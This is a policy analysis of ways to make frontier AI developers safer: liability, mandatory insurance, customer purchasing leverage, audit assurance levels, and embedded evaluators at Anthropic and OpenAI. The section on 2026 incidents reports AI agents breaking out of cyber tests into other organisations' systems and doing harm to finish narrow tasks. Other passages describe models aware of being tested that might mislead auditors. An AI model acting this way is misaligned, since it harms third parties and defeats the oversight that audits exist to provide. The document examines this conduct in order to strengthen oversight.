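A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that didn't happen. If it chose 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, since a regulator has to guess earlier and with less evidence, but it doesn't make the jury's estimate reliable.

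A more serious difficulty, which Weil acknowledges, is that near misses may not precede catastrophes. If only one in ten equally dangerous systems caused a small accident first, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for each system instead of $2 billion. The court could multiply the award by ten, but only if it knew how rare near misses were. Developers might also find it cheaper to prevent the small accidents than the large ones. A filter that stopped an AI system from lying to trial participants would save a developer from lawsuits, even if the system would still deceive people when more was at stake.

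### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or persuade investors to put up the money instead, couldn't deploy the model. A cautious insurer or investor would therefore have a say in whether a model was deployed, before anyone was hurt.

Cristian Trout, who works for the insurance start-up AIUC, proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that AI liability be modelled on the rules for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators must insure each site, currently for $500 million. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion, and they are not liable for anything beyond that. Trout recommends strict but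 limited liability for AI events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer, and the developer would have to be insured.

Weil opposes copying the nuclear law. He argues that engineers know how to make a power plant safe and regulators can require it, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the whole risk. The formula supports part of this objection. If liability were limited to $20 billion, the precaution in the example would be worth at most $20 million to any developer. That is four times as much as before for the developer with $5 billion but a fifth as much for the one with $100 billion, and the richest developers tend to train the most capable models.

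Trout's 2025 article accepts that insurance would do little about the judgment-proof problem at the largest companies. It argues that insurers could still correct developers' mistakes, such as overconfidence and spending too little on safety research as they compete for customers. It favours making insurance mandatory only for catastrophic risks, in a way that leads a few major developers to form a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Each developer would then have money at stake in the others' safety. Trout works for AIUC, which is a possible conflict of interest, although AIUC didn't fund the research.

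Some risks are too large even for such a pool. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on risk. For a disaster that even the government couldn't pay for, the premium would work like a tax on risk, and the government could spend the money on safety.

### Would insurers make developers safer?

Insurance can also make a developer more careless. A developer that pays the same premium whatever precautions it takes has less reason to spend money on them, a problem called moral hazard. Insurers try to counter this by inspecting customers, making them bear part of each loss, and charging careful ones less. An insurer could refuse to cover a frontier developer until an independent auditor had tested its protection against theft of its model weights.

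Whether an insurer would insist on the precaution depends on how much of the loss it covers. Suppose it covers the first $20 billion of the $1 trillion catastrophe. The $300 million precaution then reduces its expected loss by only $20 million, from $60 million to $40 million. The insurer might not insist on the precaution, and if it did, a rival might offer cover without it. Trout's single insurer would have no rivals, which is a good argument for that proposal, but even that insurer would have little financial reason to demand $300 million of work. If a law made the audit compulsory, the insurer would mostly be checking compliance with somebody else's rule.

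Supporters of insurance expect insurers to be able to cover AI risks without a long record of losses. Insurers already cover some nuclear accidents and terrorism by modelling how an event might happen, although governments back much of that cover. Trout expects AI insurers to use similar models, advise developers and lobby for stricter rules. Some insurers may see AI cover as a chance to earn premiums. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends insurance disputes, told Carrier Management that some might charge extra for AI risks instead of excluding them, because customers dislike broad exclusions.

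But those customers are mostly buying ordinary business insurance. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would apply to many of the ways an AI catastrophe might unfold. Insurers in the United States hold about $1.1 trillion in surplus capital for all property and casualty risks. One $1 trillion event would use up nearly all of it, and an insurer can't spread the risk by covering more developers if those developers share the same weaknesses.

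Insurers also won't learn from experience what to charge any time soon. By the rule of three, they would need 1,500 years of operation without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that a developer's annual risk was below 0.2%. Ten developers operating at once could provide that record in 150 years, but only if their models stayed the same. Unless catastrophe coverage becomes mandatory, insurers will probably go on covering leaks and hallucinations and excluding catastrophes. Under a mandate, they could plausibly cover the first few billion dollars of losses, which would help victims of a moderate disaster and give someone outside the developer a reason to ask about safety.

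### Purchasing as leverage

Large customers could press AI developers for safety checks without waiting for a new law. According to Fortune (2026), sales to organisations have become central to the business of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic says that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 use Claude. If those banks refused to buy from any developer without an outside audit of its unreleased models, developers would have to take the demand seriously.

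But each bank would pay for a benefit that went mostly to other people. If a large bank would bear 0.1% of the harm from the $1 trillion catastrophe, the precaution in the example is worth $1 million to it. Moving dozens of products to another developer's model and revalidating them could easily cost more. Trout similarly argues that customers discipline companies fairly well over product defects, but much less well over accidents that hurt outsiders.

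Banks use their bargaining power mostly to protect their own interests. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that banks fear that sharing proprietary knowledge with developers could help train future competitors. A joint requirement would reduce the burden on any one bank, and the certifying organisation that the FDIC is planning with trade groups could write one. Governments, which also buy AI, could do the same, and they have more reason than a bank to consider harm to others. The requirement would have to apply to the developer as a whole, because a condition on the loan-file assistant wouldn't cover a model still in training.

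### How banks responded to Mythos

Banks' interests align more closely with the public's on cyberattacks than on any other catastrophic risk. Banks are obvious targets, and they run much of the same software as hospitals and power companies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public but, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave about 50 organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. JPMorgan was the only bank among the partners Anthropic named.

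On the day Glasswing launched, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of the largest banks to warn them, as Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) describes. Canada's bank regulator named Mythos in an April email to banks' technology chiefs, according to Stanciuc's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (2026).

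*Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (Reuters, 2026) cites sources who said Mythos was finding hundreds to thousands of flaws of low or moderate severity and was good at combining several minor ones into a serious attack. Banks were fixing some flaws in days that might previously have waited weeks. The large banks also shared findings with smaller ones, which lacked access to Mythos and would have struggled to afford it at five times the price of Anthropic's best widely available model. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, said he thought hundreds of the bank's people were working on the problem full time.

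To make time for this, the Federal Reserve and the OCC postponed some cyber examinations of the largest banks, according to Claims Journal's *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (2026). Its sources said the delay didn't mean less oversight. The OCC was trying Mythos itself, but the Federal Reserve had no access for at least three months after warning the banks, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). British authorities told financial firms on 15 May to take "active steps" against such models, but relied on existing guidance and added no new rules.

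It is harder to tell how much safer everyone became. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had separately reported 530 to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, who had fixed 75. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic had already said that publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers and that many fixes were still due within the usual 90 days. The best evidence of a public benefit comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Anyone who updated Firefox got those fixes without needing a contract.

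Self-interest therefore led banks to reduce the damage that a dangerous model could do, but it is much less clear that self-interest made the developer more careful. Anthropic had restricted Mythos before most banks knew what it could do, and a White House adviser said the company had agreed to hold back the public release until officials were ready. In June, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations, but each had to meet Anthropic's requirements (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), so the supplier was setting conditions for the buyers. Later that month, Anthropic shut down two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because the government ordered it to (Crosman, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, 2026). The government was worried that people could get around the models' safeguards, a risk that Anthropic called minimal.

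### Did buyers change their contracts or suppliers?

At least one contract between a developer and its customers changed in a way that benefited outsiders. Glasswing partners had signed a nondisclosure agreement that kept their findings inside the programme. In May, Anthropic freed them to share flaws with regulators, other companies and the public, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. The news came on the day that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, published a letter demanding this. He argued that a large organisation with Mythos should be free to warn smaller ones, such as hospitals, that run the same systems. Anthropic had told its partners about the change a few days earlier, so the letter may not have caused it, and the partners may have asked for it themselves.

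There is less evidence of change after July, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised organisations to check whether their agreements require notice when an incident starts in a vendor's systems and reaches theirs. This advice doesn't show that any organisation obtained such a clause. Crosman (2026), in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*, treated the incidents as a reason for banks to be vigilant while they adopted the technology. By late November, Barclays was running 120,000 client emails a day through Claude.

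Some banks may have negotiated stricter terms without the public knowing, since these contracts are confidential. But the incidents gave banks little reason to leave Anthropic. Its models attacked other companies, and Anthropic said that its tests had run on systems separate from customers' data.

Banks have complained more openly about the cost. PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026) reports that in December Dimon compared paying AI companies for protection against AI threats to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists". AI companies could satisfy that complaint by lowering their prices, which wouldn't make their next models safer.

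## Can an audit made for customers find a catastrophic risk?

Customers may be unable to make a developer more careful, but the audits they rely on could still reveal a danger. This is unlikely for most catastrophic risks, because the auditor doesn't examine the systems where the danger arises. The main exception is theft, if the company included its research machines in the security audit.

### What a customer's auditor doesn't see

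The loan-file bank wants to know about one service, so the vendor's auditor examines only that. A catastrophe could start anywhere in the company that trained the model, including in a model that nobody has bought yet. In a January 2026 paper proposing audits of frontier developers, Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws the wrong conclusion about a company from accurate findings about one part of it. A developer may run research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than its public product. Its customer login system may be excellent while the machines that hold unreleased weights are poorly protected. Thieves have already taken AI research from at least two frontier developers, according to the paper.

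An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor visits about once a year. Annual visits are frequent enough to check policies and job descriptions, but a developer can change a model's tools, filters or standing instructions in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. They also want a new review after each major release or serious incident, with automated checks in between.

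The customer's auditor examines records more than models. Meeting minutes can show that a developer tested whether a model could help someone with biological weapons before releasing it. But judging the quality of that test requires access to the model with its safeguards off, the full results, and enough knowledge of biology to interpret them.

The company being audited also largely sets the criteria, as a vendor does when it accepts a 5% error rate on tax returns. A bank that finds this limit too loose can buy from another vendor, but people who might die in a pandemic can't choose another developer. The case for having an outsider set the limit is therefore much stronger for catastrophic risk.

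Customer audits rely on written statements from managers. This is usually reasonable for loan software, since a bank will probably discover a lie when wrong figures turn up in its files. A lie about a model in training might stay hidden for years, and a developer competing with rivals has a motive to tell one. The model might also mislead the auditor. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a check just before release isn't enough, partly because models can be aware that they are being tested.

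A SOC 2 report goes to customers in confidence, and the audit report behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is normally private. Most people at risk from a catastrophe would see neither. Publishing the full reports would help thieves and rivals, so Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators.

### Four levels of assurance

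The proposed audits would cover four categories of risk. The first three are deliberate misuse, behaviour that the developer didn't intend, and information security failures such as the theft of model weights. The fourth, "emergent social phenomena", includes emotional dependence on chatbots and help with self-harm, so the audits would also cover harms well short of catastrophe. They would not cover broad economic disruption. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents and found that the categories covered every case that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm.

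In each category, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. How much a reader could rely on the result would depend on the audit's AI Assurance Level (AAL).

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000–600,000 |
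| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Parts of the models' inner workings, samples of training records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and nobody is lying | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | All models, training data and decisions, and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
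| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, computer hardware and unannounced visits | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer says that its new model can't help a novice make a virus. An AAL-1 auditor might run her own tests for three weeks and report that she found no sign that it could. She could miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, or a second model that the developer didn't mention. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the developer's tests, check whether it had published only the favorable results, and confirm that customers get the model she examined.

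At AAL-3, auditors would account for the company's computing power, so a large hidden training run would leave a noticeable amount unaccounted for. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the developer will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't feasible yet, but in January they guessed that these might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, if serious investment began soon. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a developer as rich as Anthropic. People with the right skills are scarcer, and so are methods for showing an outsider sensitive material without leaking it.

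Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would benefit from demand for such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the insurance start-up AIUC. This calls for some caution about the paper's recommendations, but less about the limits it describes, because those include what the contributors' own kind of work can miss.

### Lessons from accounting and aviation

The idea of assurance levels comes partly from accounting, where a review gives "limited" assurance and a full audit gives "reasonable" assurance. Accountants also distinguish errors from fraud. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-1 and AAL-2 to catch some honest mistakes but to be much worse at catching deliberate deception.

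They also want a body to oversee the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was found to have missed or tolerated misleading accounts. The board inspects accounting firms and can punish them. A similar body for AI could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation, which would be a stronger deterrent than one reader's dissatisfaction.

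Aviation also uses reasonable assurance. Its engineers often write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. An AAL-2 auditor would check most or all of a developer's safety case. Relying on the company's account can be dangerous. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two of its employees had misled the US aviation regulator about the flight software involved. The regulator had legal powers and long experience, but it still depended on what Boeing's staff told it.

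The AAL scale is meant for audits of frontier developers, so placing SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 on it takes some judgement. A SOC 2 Type 2 audit resembles AAL-2 in one respect, because the accountant gathers direct evidence on whether controls worked over a period of months. But the audit mostly covers information security, often only for systems that serve customers. On misuse and unintended behaviour it falls below AAL-1, because the accountant doesn't test the model for dangerous abilities.

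An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does roughly the organisational half of an AAL-1 audit by reading documents and interviewing staff about who decides what. The auditor may also inspect release records, as an AAL-2 auditor would, but does not do the technical half of an AAL-1 audit, so the certificate as a whole falls below AAL-1 too.

### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI got out of cybersecurity tests and into other organisations' systems. These incidents give a rough idea of what customer-facing certificates can miss.

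Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The same outside partner built all four tests. As usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds before release.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts and reported them on 30 July. Assembling files for METR, an outside reviewer, helped staff discover in August that the search had missed some transcripts. These contained the fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system in January.

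Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. No human auditor could search that many transcripts, but Anthropic was relying on its own model to judge its own models.

An auditor who sampled records would have had little chance of finding the incidents. If each of the first three incidents took up one transcript, an auditor who read 300 of the 141,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 0.6% chance of seeing at least one of the three. The auditor would have had to read about 29,000 transcripts to have an even chance of seeing one.

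Testers can find a problem much more quickly by running the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a tester would have about a 90% chance of seeing the problem within ten runs. The institute no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

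Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two problems in the models. The models reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might have caught part of the security failure by asking whether anyone had checked that the partner's test environment was sealed off, but would have had no method for finding the model problems.

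Anthropic already had its certificate, but it is unclear whether the certificate covered these tests. In its announcement, Anthropic described policies for how it designs, develops and deploys AI, which could include tests of unreleased models, but it didn't define the certificate's scope. Even if the tests were in scope, the January incident and its discovery in August could both have fallen between two annual visits.

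OpenAI is a weaker test of ISO/IEC 42001 because the company may not have been certified. It had a SOC 2 report and ISO security certification, but neither prevented its agents from breaking into Hugging Face during a cyber test. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model couldn't have caught this incident either, because it happened much earlier in development.

The certifiers had checked management and security controls, but most of the failures were in how models behaved during a poorly isolated test. A risk officer who took a certificate as evidence that such failures couldn't happen would have misread it.

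### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses dangers that a bank's questionnaire rarely covers, including those from unreleased models and from the use of models inside the company. One section considers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It argues that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that serious undiscovered misalignment is unlikely, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit the harm.

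Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

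The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A bank with only the public version would therefore have had a more favorable view of the monitoring, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see confidential material.

This was still a light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, so they couldn't check its claims against the company's records. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues counted METR's similar review from October 2025 among the first AAL-1 audits.

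In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier risk report of Anthropic's didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI systems that automate AI research, and Anthropic planned to revise the report. A customer's auditor could hardly have raised this objection, because no customer had asked for an opinion on the subject.

The August report also disclosed a gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, that the company hadn't noticed for eleven months. The gap worsened the company's assessment of chemical and biological risk. If Anthropic had included these classifiers in a Type 2 SOC 2 audit, the accountant would have had a fair chance of finding the gap without knowing any biology.

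### Assessors inside the companies

After the summer's incidents, both developers agreed to let outsiders work inside their companies. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions.

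OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations, each with a narrower job:

| Assessor | Team and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and error, then the monitoring of its models |
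| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | Researchers who study models' inner workings | Problems during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the audit in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read selected tests, many transcripts, documents from OpenAI's safety case, and the raw reasoning that models write before they answer. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. Payment is a common reason for auditors to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat showed, and Transluce takes none.

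OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, and Transluce can disclose whether the redactions significantly affected its conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although much of the catastrophic risk arises from such models. The full report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on a finding about an unreleased model, but the public wouldn't learn of it.

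According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employee interviews unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, though, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it could also keep Apollo from publishing a true account that no document supports.

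Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised employee-like access in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that several safety researchers thought the programme fell well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

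Deeper access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the result. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The evidence is in a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers catch up.

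METR listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is better than leaving evidence out without saying so, because readers know how much they have to take on trust. They still can't judge whether METR interpreted the missing evidence correctly, and METR acknowledged that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

By the standards of Brundage and colleagues, METR's work at Anthropic looks closest to AAL-2, and the OpenAI pilots fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Apollo had four months and access to training records, which fits AAL-2, while Transluce had six weeks, which fits AAL-1. None comes near AAL-3, which would let auditors examine any system or decision and require someone other than the developer to pay them.

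### How far they resemble bank examiners

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison holds in some respects, because someone who works in the building for months can follow up on an odd answer, see how staff behave between formal reviews and ask for a record that nobody thought to offer.

The main difference between bank examiners and METR is legal power. A US bank examiner can demand records that a bank would rather keep private, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Bank regulators can also order a bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its managers. METR has its access because Anthropic granted it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't a real check, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

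Gyges also doubts that METR is independent and considers it understaffed. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from those companies. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. But few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of them know each other. Staffing may improve, since METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*.

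Assessors with deep access also become targets. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, and believes that no sensitive information was exposed. METR's SOC 2 report is therefore useful to a developer that is about to share secrets with METR.

Legal powers aren't enough by themselves. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. Bank examinations are also mostly confidential, so the public usually learns less from them than it has learned from METR. An embedded assessor's best tool is the ability to publish, which works if the developer cares about its reputation and readers can still understand the problem after redactions.

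If METR concluded that a model in training at Anthropic was dangerous, it could warn the company and, as far as confidentiality rules allowed, the public, but it couldn't order Anthropic to stop training it. The European Commission has some of the powers that embedded assessors like METR lack, including the power to restrict a model.
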